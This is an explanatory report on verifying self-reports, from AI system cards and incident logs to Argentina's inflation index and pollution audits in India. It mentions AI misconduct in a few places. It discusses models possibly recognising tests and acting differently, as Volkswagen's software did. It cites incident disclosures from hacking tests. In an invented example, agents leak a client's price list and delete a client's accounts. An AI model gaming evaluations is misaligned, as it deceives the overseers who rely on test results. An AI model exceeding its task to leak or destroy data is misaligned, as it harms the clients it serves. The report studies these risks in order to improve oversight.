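# Checking what AI developers and governments report about AI capabilities, incidents and safety

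## What AI developers and governments report, and why it is hard to check

Most of what the public knows about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the organisations that build or use it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are *frontier developers*, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish their own accounts of what those models can do, what has gone wrong with them and how safe they are. Government agencies do the same for the automated systems they run. Each account is a *self-report*, a statement about a system's performance, failures or safety by the body that builds, runs or benefits from it. Customers, investors, journalists and legislators rely on self-reports because they often have nothing else.

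Checking self-reported information was a problem before AI. Governments publish their own inflation figures, and some have falsified them. Factories report their own emissions, and states declare their nuclear material to inspectors. People in those fields have spent decades learning how to test reports from self-interested parties, and much of what they learned applies to AI.

### Three kinds of claim

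*Capability claims* describe what a system can do. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours in pre-release testing. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets software check every step.

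*Incident claims* describe what went wrong. In a document dated 1 September 2026 about the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred to "recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved during tests of their hacking skills.

*Safety claims* concern how likely a system is to cause serious harm. One source of such harm is alignment risk, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the incident disclosures. A safety claim can therefore depend on incident claims, and any gap in the incident record also affects the risk estimate.

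Developers publish these claims in a few standard documents. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests of it and their results. A *risk report* argues at greater length that the remaining danger is acceptable. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misaligned models has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that the company has thought of the right threats. An *incident notice* describes a particular failure. Some notices are voluntary, and others are required by law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*). Government statements include official statistics, lists of the software that agencies use, and declarations under treaties.

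### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Much of the evidence is secret. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it did not disclose their size, architecture, training data or training methods, as the education company DeepLearning.AI noted in *Behold Mythos!*. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology that Mythos lacks. Organisations must apply to Anthropic to use Mythos, so outsiders without approval cannot repeat the company's hacking tests on it. Anthropic also removes some information from its risk reports before publishing them, and one model in the August 2026 report is labelled "Model 2". Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous biological task could help someone else carry it out.

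Repeating a test also takes money and time. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 on nine *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, relays the figures: an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task, and 275 million tokens in all. Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure a model's output. At the list price of $40 per million tokens, the output alone comes to $11,000. A university group would struggle to pay that for every new model, though a specialist firm can afford it.

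Tests with human participants are even harder to repeat. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who regularly reviews system cards, quotes Anthropic's results from a test in which people worked on demanding scientific tasks with Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In a scenario about rare earths, 14 of 16 said so. These are the participants' own estimates, and checking them would require recruiting comparable people and getting access to the restricted model.

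A developer holds the evidence about its model and also has the most at stake. It sells the model it grades, chooses the tests and decides which result would count as alarming. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next threshold for biological danger, but complained that he could not tell what higher number would have reached it. Without a stated number, an outsider can check the measurements but not whether they support the conclusion.

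Anthropic's corrections give an idea of how much readers have to take on trust. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) amended the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and a later section gave it as "very low". A careful reader could have noticed the contradiction, but not known which was right. In the same list of changes, the company withdrew its description of a grading change on one benchmark, because the published scores came from runs without that change. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April, one day after the date on the card, it removed a quotation that a different model had produced. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these corrections, but nobody could have found the last two errors by reading the documents, and readers cannot know how many similar errors remain.

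Finally, the systems change within months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described Fable 5.1, which arrived in September, as an improvement on the June release, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's safety claims changed too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still described Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Less than six weeks later, the company settled on "low" for Fable 5's successor. A research group that began a three-month study of Fable 5 in June would have published its findings after Anthropic had replaced the model. Checks after release do not currently make up for this. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring of AI systems in use remains underdeveloped compared with testing before release.

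### Correctness and completeness

A report is *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Completeness is harder to check, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose a company rents out AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Every quarter it publishes a log of serious incidents, and the latest log has ten entries. One entry reports that an agent emailed a customer's price list to a competitor on 9 February. A checker obtains the transcript of the run behind each entry (the record of what the agent did), calls the customers, and finds that all ten entries are true. But on 14 March another agent deleted a client's accounts, and the company settled the matter privately and left it out of the log. Checking the ten entries again would not reveal this eleventh incident.

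A checker can test whether a company's incident log is correct by verifying each entry, but testing whether it is complete requires a source that the company did not compile, such as customer complaints, insurance claims or a cloud provider's records. For example, if a log has ten entries and complaints reveal eight serious incidents, six of which are in the log, then the log has captured three quarters of the incidents known from elsewhere. If it captured the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 13 (10 divided by 0.75). Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent. Private settlements break that assumption because clients who have signed confidentiality agreements do not complain in public, so the same incidents can be missing from both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

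Whether a report is complete also depends on what it is supposed to include. If the company counts an incident as serious only when it costs a client more than $1 million, the log may include every serious incident by that definition and still omit most of what readers want to know. Claims about capabilities and safety can be incomplete in the same way. A developer may publish a correct benchmark score but leave out nine runs that scored lower, or support a safety claim with true findings but omit the unfavourable ones.

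A developer can report a score correctly and completely but still conclude more from it than it supports. Companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then announce broad abilities such as "reasoning". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to check for this by asking what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

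### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Figures tend to be least reliable where the most depends on them. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, helped explain why in the 1970s. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and that the indicator will then distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Some American cities, for instance, judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints, or by recording them only once they had solved the crime. Outsiders could hardly detect this, because every case on file could be true and no independent record of complaints existed to show which ones were missing.

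Campbell took another example from schools in Texarkana, where an experimental programme paid contractors according to the gains in pupils' test scores. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census and suspected the vote counts, even though officials protected the votes with elaborate precautions and the census with very few. Campbell thought people were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census.

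Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, came to a similar conclusion from monetary policy. In a 1975 paper, quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, he wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. By his own account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of an encyclopaedia-style entry, central banks began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist, later gave the law its popular form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

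Campbell was mostly concerned with people who manipulate a figure. Goodhart's law can apply even when the figure is accurate, because it may no longer track what it was meant to measure. Benchmark scores are open to both problems. Gasser and colleagues recount that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that material from several benchmarks had accidentally entered the training data. A score on such a test may be an accurate count of right answers and still partly measure familiarity with the questions. Gasser and colleagues also see a parallel with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. They argue that an AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone instructing it to. There is evidence that frontier models can notice when they are being tested. This does not establish that a particular model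 exploits the knowledge, but Anthropic lists the possibility among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report.

Neither observation is a law in the strict sense. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and Goodhart called his sentence a throwaway line based on limited observation. Campbell also named exceptions, such as the American cost-of-living index, which seemed to him relatively immune to distortion. Goodhart also argued that an authority that has set a target wants to show that it has met it, and so may overlook manipulation by the people it supervises. A government that checks a company may therefore have its own stake in the result.

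### Three remedies

*Provenance* is the documented origin and handling of a piece of evidence, from its creation to the person who relies on it. For a test score, this is a record of the exact model version, the questions, the transcripts, the grading and every later change. With such a record, a checker could have traced the misattributed quotation in the Mythos Preview system card to the model that produced it. A developer can strengthen the record by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, on the day of the test. If anyone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the published one. Provenance mainly helps with correctness. It helps with completeness only if the system numbers every run at the start, so that a deleted run leaves a gap in the numbering.

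In *independent sampling*, an outsider measures items that the reporter did not choose. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met its standard for an employee. This suggests that high scores overstate how useful the models are in at least one workplace, though it does not refute any developer's score, since the tasks were different.

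Sampling can also uncover omissions. In the invented example, a checker could draw agent runs at random from the company's raw records and look for incidents missing from the log. If a share *p* of all runs contains such an incident, a sample of *n* runs will include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A sample of 300 runs has about a 95 percent chance of including an affected run if one run in 100 is affected, but only about a 3 percent chance if one in 10,000 is. Rare disasters, which matter most for safety, are the hardest to find by sampling. The method also fails if the company can delete runs before the draw.

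*Incentive-compatible reporting* is an arrangement under which telling the truth serves the reporter better than lying or staying silent. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $1 million in lost business, and the company has a 5 percent chance of getting caught if it hides the incident. Hiding is cheaper unless the penalty for it exceeds $20 million. A regulator can raise the penalty, improve the odds of discovery by protecting whistleblowers, or make disclosure cheaper by reducing fines for prompt reports. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, apply a related idea to statistical predictions, such as a bank's forecast of who will repay a loan. For each candidate formula, the designer calculates how applicants would adjust their data in response, then judges the formula on the adjusted data. Under certain assumptions about the cost of manipulation,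 the resulting predictions are manipulation-proof. However, the designer has to know that cost, and few regulators know what it costs a developer to hide an incident. Gasser and colleagues recommend a cruder protection, using several evaluators with different incentives (evaluators are outside bodies that test models or review a developer's evidence).

Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as inflation figures and the crash reports of driverless cars:

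- Who made the report?
- What did they gain by it?
- What evidence existed that they did not control?
- Did the check reach correctness, completeness or both?

Anthropic made its claim about the Fermat proof on a page that advertises the model. Anyone who has the formalised proof can check whether it is correct by running it through proof-checking software that Anthropic does not control. An outsider would need the company's own logs to confirm the 30 hours, or to find out how much the engineers helped and how many other attempts failed.

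## False inflation and growth figures, and how economists detected them

Outsiders cannot recalculate last month's inflation figure, because the statistics office keeps its price records confidential and shops have since changed their prices. But they can start collecting their own prices. Several groups did this in Argentina between 2007 and 2015, and their results showed that the official inflation rate was far too low.

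### Argentina's official inflation rate

Inflation in Argentina passed 12 percent in 2005. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes how the government then interfered with INDEC, the national statistics office. During 2006 officials pressed the staff to adopt methods that would lower the rate. They asked which shops the price collectors visited, and they wanted the index to use government-controlled prices even for goods the shops did not have on sale. In early 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index, and replaced her with an assistant to the secretary of commerce. The official monthly inflation rate fell from 1.1 percent in January to 0.4 percent in February. INDEC stopped publishing several detailed price series and announced "methodological changes" but never disclosed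 what they were.

Understating inflation reduced the interest the government owed on inflation-linked bonds. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, doubts that these savings explain the policy. He thinks the government wanted to hide a rise in inflation that it believed was temporary, and then found the lie harder to admit each year. Investors noticed quickly, and the government had to pay much higher interest on new debt.

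### A price index from supermarket websites

Alberto Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected prices by web scraping. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, his software read the websites of large supermarkets in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela and saved the price of each product. The average retailer had about 20,750 products.

He turned these prices into an index in three steps. Within each category, such as milk, he took the geometric mean of the day's price changes. He multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for the category. Then he averaged the categories, using the weights that the national statistics office itself gives them:

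S<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (w<sub>j</sub> / W) × I<sub>j,t</sub>

Here I<sub>j,t</sub> is the index for category j on day t, w<sub>j</sub> is its official weight and W is the sum of the weights. Because he used the official weights, a gap between his index and the government's cannot come from different assumptions about what households buy. He compared his index with the official index for the same kinds of goods (food, drinks and household products).

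In Chile, the online index rose by an average of 3.00 percent a year and the official index by 3.19 percent. In Venezuela, the averages were 27.43 and 29.38 percent. The online indexes also followed the main trends in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, however, online inflation averaged 20.14 percent a year and official inflation 8.38 percent. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while its official index rose by 35 percent.

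This evidence is much stronger because the same software and nearly the same formula reproduce the official inflation rate in four other Latin American countries. Those results make it hard to object that prices on websites behave differently from prices in shops, as the Argentine government could have done. It had already dismissed earlier private estimates as small and unrepresentative.

Cavallo also tested other explanations. A second Argentine supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, gave a similar result. So did an index of 597 products that had been under price controls at some point. He rebuilt the basket of 45 basic foods that INDEC uses to measure extreme poverty and found that its cost had risen by 91 percent, while the official figure was 31 percent. In March 2008 striking farmers blocked roads and food prices jumped, but the official cost of the basket hardly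 changed.

Nobody outside the government knew how INDEC arrived at its numbers, but Cavallo found a simple rule that fits them. An index built from one third of each day's online inflation closely resembles the official one. He infers that someone probably left the individual prices alone and altered the totals at the end of the calculation, a stage that only a handful of employees see. The official rate therefore rose and fell at the right times. The monthly movements of official and online inflation matched more closely in Argentina than in any of the other countries. A check of timing alone would have passed the Argentine figures and raised doubts about Brazil's.

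The false inflation rate also conflicted with other government statistics. Statisticians calculate real economic growth by subtracting the effect of rising prices, which they measure with the GDP deflator. The deflator had closely followed consumer prices before 2007, but by December 2012 it showed inflation of about 20 percent while the consumer price index showed 10. According to Cavallo and his co-authors, the government could not lower the deflator to 10 percent because real growth would then have been an implausible 15 percent or more.

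The online index covers goods that make up just under half of Argentina's consumer basket, leaving out items such as rent and transport, and its main version relies on one retailer in one city. It is therefore better evidence that the official rate was wrong than of what the true rate was. Other sources help to estimate the true rate. Nine provincial statistical offices with their own price collectors, an index Bevacqua set up after her dismissal, and private consultants all produced figures roughly 10 percentage points above the official rate. These sources were not completely independent, since Bevacqua's index may have borrowed some of its 2007 data from Cavallo's project, but the provinces collected their own prices.

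The government tried to silence these sources. In 2011 it fined consultants 500,000 pesos and threatened them with prosecution. A judge rejected the fines. Opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, began to publish an average of the consultants' estimates. Provinces that depended on federal money came under pressure, and seven of them said they would stop publishing. Cavallo could continue because his software collected the prices from abroad. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in February 2013, but Argentina kept publishing its official index until a new government suspended it in December 2015.

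### Whether citizens believed the official rate

Household surveys suggest that Argentines soon stopped taking INDEC's number at face value, because their expectations of inflation moved towards the unofficial estimates. In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whether people ignored the official figure or corrected it. Their online survey had 3,138 participants. They told 2,388 of them, at random, that annual inflation was about 10, 20 or 30 percent according to either an official or an unofficial source. The other 750, the control group, heard nothing. Each message was true, because several indicators of both kinds were in circulation. The participants then estimated inflation over the past year. Their average answers, in percent, were as follows:

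| Rate in the message | Official source | Unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 28.6 | 26.4 |
| 20 percent | 33.6 | 28.9 |
| 30 percent | 42.1 | 34.8 |

People who heard an official inflation figure of 10 percent gave almost the same answer as people who heard an unofficial figure of 20 percent. An official 20 percent had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 30 percent. Participants behaved as if they added 10 points to any official number, which was about the true size of the gap. Bayesian learning predicts this, because a person who believes that a source understates inflation by 10 points should add those points back and then weigh the result against everything else they know.

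The sample was not representative of Argentina. About 61 percent had finished college or similar studies, against 16 percent of the population, and only 24 percent had voted for President Cristina Kirchner, who won 54 percent of the vote. The researchers got similar results when they reweighted the answers to match the population. They also warn that about half of the reaction measured in such experiments can be spurious, for instance because people shift their answers towards any number they have just heard.

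People could correct the official figures because unofficial ones were on the front pages, so they knew the direction and size of the bias. Participants also reacted almost twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation, even when it came from unofficial sources. The researchers suspect that years of manipulation had taught people to distrust good news from any source, but they could not test this.

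### Reported growth and satellite night lights

Growth figures are harder to check than prices, because websites list prices but not a country's output. However, satellites record how bright each country is at night, and richer places usually use more light. The economist Luis Martinez used these light records to test whether authoritarian governments exaggerate growth in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, which first circulated in 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2022.

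His method compares democracies with autocracies without calculating any country's true output. For each country and year, he took the reported gross domestic product (GDP), the brightness of the country's lights, and a rating of political freedom from the American organisation Freedom House. He then used a regression to estimate how much reported GDP grows for each 1 percent growth in lights, and whether this *elasticity* depends on the rating. Suppose lights grow by 10 percent in both a democracy and an autocracy, and the democracy reports 3 percent GDP growth while the autocracy reports 4. If lights track real output equally well in both, the extra percentage point is probably exaggeration.

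The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Martinez found that the elasticity is higher in more authoritarian countries, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study gives the example of a government that reports true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent. In an interview with VOA (2022), the American public broadcaster, Martinez said that the press, opposition legislators and freedom of information requests restrain governments in democracies and are largely absent elsewhere.

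The gap remained after Martinez controlled for many differences between autocracies and democracies that might affect lighting, such as income and dependence on farming. He also found that the gap widens when a government has more reason to exaggerate or faces fewer constraints. Differences in lighting alone would not easily explain that pattern.

Later work has made economists more cautious about lights in general. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, studied counties in China and the United States and districts in Indonesia. They found that the elasticity changes with the size of the area, the share of city districts, the period and the satellite. Satellites usually pass over at about 1.30 or 3 in the morning, long after evening shopping has ended. In an earlier experiment they cite, researchers lit up dark wilderness with 1,000-watt lamps, and the older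 satellites, whose data Martinez used, detected them on only half the nights. In the United States, total light has been falling while the economy grows.

Gibson and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2012 study that introduced economists to night lights. Changes in a country's lights had seemed to explain 77 percent of the changes in its GDP. The share fell to 21 percent when Gibson and colleagues excluded the part explained by worldwide changes from year to year.

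They mainly criticize research that takes an elasticity from whole countries and applies it to villages or beaches. Martinez compared countries with countries, so that criticism does not apply to him directly. But his result depends on honest autocracies having the same elasticity as democracies, which becomes less certain the more the elasticity varies for reasons other than misreporting. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) adds a practical difficulty. Lights can predict the level of local activity in places such as Italy and the United States, but only after researchers have calibrated the conversion with trustworthy local data, which a country with suspect figures may not have. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate on average is fairly good, but the figure of 35 percent is less certain, and it cannot show that a particular government lied.

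### The dispute over China's growth

China's national accounts rest largely on data from local governments, which reward officials for meeting growth targets. China's National Bureau of Statistics knows that local figures are inflated and adjusts them. From 2003 to 2016, the sum of local GDP figures was 5 or 6 percent higher than the national GDP the bureau published, according to *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

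In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined whether Beijing had corrected local figures enough. They re-estimated the output of industrial and trading firms from value-added tax records and other indicators that local officials are less likely to manipulate. A firm that invents sales has to pay tax on them, so exaggerating costs money. They concluded that Beijing's corrections were roughly accurate until 2008 and too small afterwards. The published version estimates that growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year below the official rate. An earlier version put the gap at 1.8 points for 2010 to 2016.

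Other economists find less distortion, or none. Carsten Holz examined the official data and the bureau's procedures in 2014 and found no clear evidence that the bureau had falsified national GDP. In 2017, Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night lights to decide how much weight to give each of China's economic indicators, and concluded that growth may have been higher than reported. John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel compared official GDP with other countries' records of their exports to China, which Beijing does not control. They found that official GDP tracked these exports more closely after 2008, the period in which Chen and his co-authors find that the accounts got worse.

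Both findings about the years after 2008 could be true. Trade records mainly test whether GDP speeds up and slows down at the right times, while tax records test its level. For years, Argentina's official inflation rate rose and fell at the right times but was at the wrong level, so the trade evidence does not rule out a steady exaggeration. In the tax estimate, a change in how well the authorities collect tax could look like a change in output. The size of any exaggeration in China's growth remains in dispute.

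### Digit tests

Some tests for invented numbers need no second measure at all. They rely on Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many collections of figures that range from small to very large, such as town populations or company accounts. The probability that a figure begins with the digit d is

P(d) = log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/d)

This gives log<sub>10</sub>(2), or 30.1 percent, for the digit 1 and log<sub>10</sub>(10/9), or 4.6 percent, for 9. Steady growth produces this pattern. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population starts with a 2, but a town of 9,000 has to grow by only 11 percent before its population starts with a 1 again. A steadily growing town therefore spends much more time with a population that starts with 1 than with one that starts with 9. People who make up figures tend to use the nine digits too evenly, and a statistical test can measure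 how far a set of numbers departs from the expected shares.

Bernhard Rauch and three colleagues applied such a test in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), using figures relevant to the European Union's deficit and debt limits that member states had reported to Eurostat, the Union's statistics office. Among euro countries, Greece's figures departed furthest from Benford's law. This result was consistent with the serious misreporting by Greece that Eurostat had already described publicly in 2010.

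A departure from Benford's law justifies a closer look but does not prove fraud. Figures that fall within a narrow range or have a legal ceiling need not follow it, and a change of definition can disturb the digits of honest data. If an investigator tests 27 honest countries and flags any result that would occur by chance one time in 20, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>27</sup>, or about 75 percent. Similarly, if the countries are ranked, one will come last even if all of them are honest.

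The test can also miss fraud. Multiplying every figure in a large collection by the same number leaves the shares of first digits unchanged, so a digit test would not detect that a government had divided all of its figures by three.

### Protecting statisticians

Outside checks are less necessary when the people who compile official figures can publish bad news safely. In Greece, Andreas Georgiou became head of the statistics office in 2010 and revised the 2009 deficit up to 15.4 percent of GDP. Eurostat accepted his figures, but Greek prosecutors charged him with inflating the deficit and harming the state, and the case went through years of acquittals and reopenings. In 2017 a court separately convicted him of sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by his office's board, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The European code of practice for statistics gives the head of an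 office sole responsibility for such decisions. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial.

In the United States, President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, on 1 August 2025. Hours earlier the bureau had reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said the numbers were rigged but gave no evidence. To succeed her, he first chose E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticized the bureau. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

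Large revisions are a normal result of how the bureau works. It bases its first estimate on a survey of employers, some of whom answer late, and once a year it compares the survey with unemployment insurance records that cover nearly all jobs. In September 2025 this comparison suggested that the economy had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than the bureau had estimated. The monthly estimates had been considerably too high, but the bureau found and published the error itself, which an agency trying to deceive the public would have had little reason to do. Critics of the bureau nevertheless took the revision as proof of their complaint.

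A successor who has seen a predecessor fired or prosecuted has a reason to avoid unwelcome results, and outsiders cannot tell whether this has affected the figures. Independent sources such as tax records therefore matter more after a dismissal. Neither the Greek nor the American case shows that later figures are false.

### What an AI counterpart needs

To test an AI developer's claims in the same way, outsiders need a second measure that the developer does not control and that tracks the quantity in the claim. Supermarket prices met both conditions in Argentina, because the government could not alter them and the comparison with four other countries had shown that they tracked inflation. It is clearer that governments do not control night lights than that the lights track economic growth.

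An outsider can check a benchmark score by rerunning the test, and can estimate the computing power behind a model from electricity use and chip purchases. An inspector can check a factory's emissions with a separate instrument. Digit tests are of little use for benchmark scores, which are percentages within a narrow range. A comparison like Martinez's, between developers under close outside scrutiny and those under little, would cover perhaps a dozen companies, whereas he had data on 184 countries over 22 years.

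Incident logs are the hardest to check. Developers do not control customer complaints, but complaints rise with the number of customers and press attention as well as with incidents. To use complaints to judge a suspect log, researchers would first have to establish how many complaints a given number of incidents normally produces. They would need some developers whose logs outsiders had already verified to do this.

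## Pollution audits in India and air monitors in China

Cavallo could show that Argentina's inflation rate was false, but he had no power to make the statistics office report honestly. A pollution regulator has some of that power, because it can decide who takes the measurements, who pays for them and what the penalty is for a false report. India and China have tried several arrangements, and economists have measured how the reports changed and, in some cases, whether pollution changed too.

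### When honesty pays

Suppose a false report gains the reporter G, someone discovers it with probability p, and discovery costs the reporter a penalty F. The lie costs pF on average, so a reporter who cares only about money will tell the truth when

pF ≥ G

Suppose a factory saves $200,000 a year by switching off its water treatment and reporting clean water. If the regulator re-measures one factory in ten each year, p is 0.1 and the penalty has to be at least $2 million. If it re-measures half of them, $400,000 is enough. Raising the penalty may cost less than hiring inspectors, but a factory worth $1 million cannot pay a $2 million fine. To keep that factory honest, the regulator has to check at least one factory in five, however large a fine the law allows. A low legal limit on fines also forces the regulator to check more factories.

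Real reporters may misjudge p, and some dislike lying however much they would gain. Regulators most easily overlook G, the amount that honesty would have cost the reporter. G includes cleanup expenses and lost customers, as well as any penalty the regulator imposes on people who admit a violation.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed how a regulator should treat people who report their own violations. Suppose inspectors find one in ten of the chemical spills that factories hide, and the penalty is $3 million. Hiding a spill then costs a factory $300,000 on average. If the regulator charges $290,000 for a spill that the factory reports itself, reporting is cheaper. The discount hardly weakens deterrence, because the factory still expects to pay nearly $300,000 per spill. Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages. The regulator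 saves the cost of detecting the spills that factories report, and the factory pays a known sum instead of risking a much larger one. However, the regulator has to keep looking for hidden spills. If inspectors found only one in 50, hiding a spill would cost $60,000 on average and factories would stop reporting.

If the regulator instead charged the full $3 million for reported spills, a factory that cared only about money would never report one. Bad publicity, dismissals and prosecutions, such as that of Andreas Georgiou in Greece, can have the same effect as a fine. An authority that punishes people for honestly reporting bad news will receive fewer such reports, and may wrongly conclude that things have improved.

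### The audit experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many highly polluting factories have to submit an environmental audit every year. The state's High Court introduced the system in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

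The rules let the regulator withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports, and they barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

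Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 plants, chosen at random, into a reformed system and left 240 in the old one as a control group. The reform had four parts:

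- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

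The reform changed all three terms of the inequality. Random assignment removed most of an auditor's main gain from a false report, which had been the prospect of more business from the plant. Backchecks raised the probability of discovery, and auditors who cheated now risked losing better-paid work. Backchecks alone would have been a much weaker deterrent. If a false report secured next year's fee of 24,000 rupees and the chance of a backcheck was one in five, the penalty would have had to be at least 120,000 rupees, or five times the fee, to deter cheating.

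To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of control plants late in the second year, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the regulator. For particles in chimney gases, auditors had reported 93 percent of the control plants as within the limit, including 73 percent that were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The backchecks found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limits, but only about 56 percent of backcheck readings were. The rate of false passes was therefore 29 percentage points.

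The reform reduced false passes by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percentage points. Auditors in the reformed system still placed 39 percent of their particle readings just below the limit, while 14 percent of backcheck readings fell in that range. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

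About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, which fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half. Plants slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest report, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

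The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reports, because part of the estimated reduction comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were real, since those plants had far exceeded the limits before.

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the backchecks. Paying for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides separate but weaker evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the new pay started. Attributing this jump to the pay requires assuming that nothing else changed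 at the same time.

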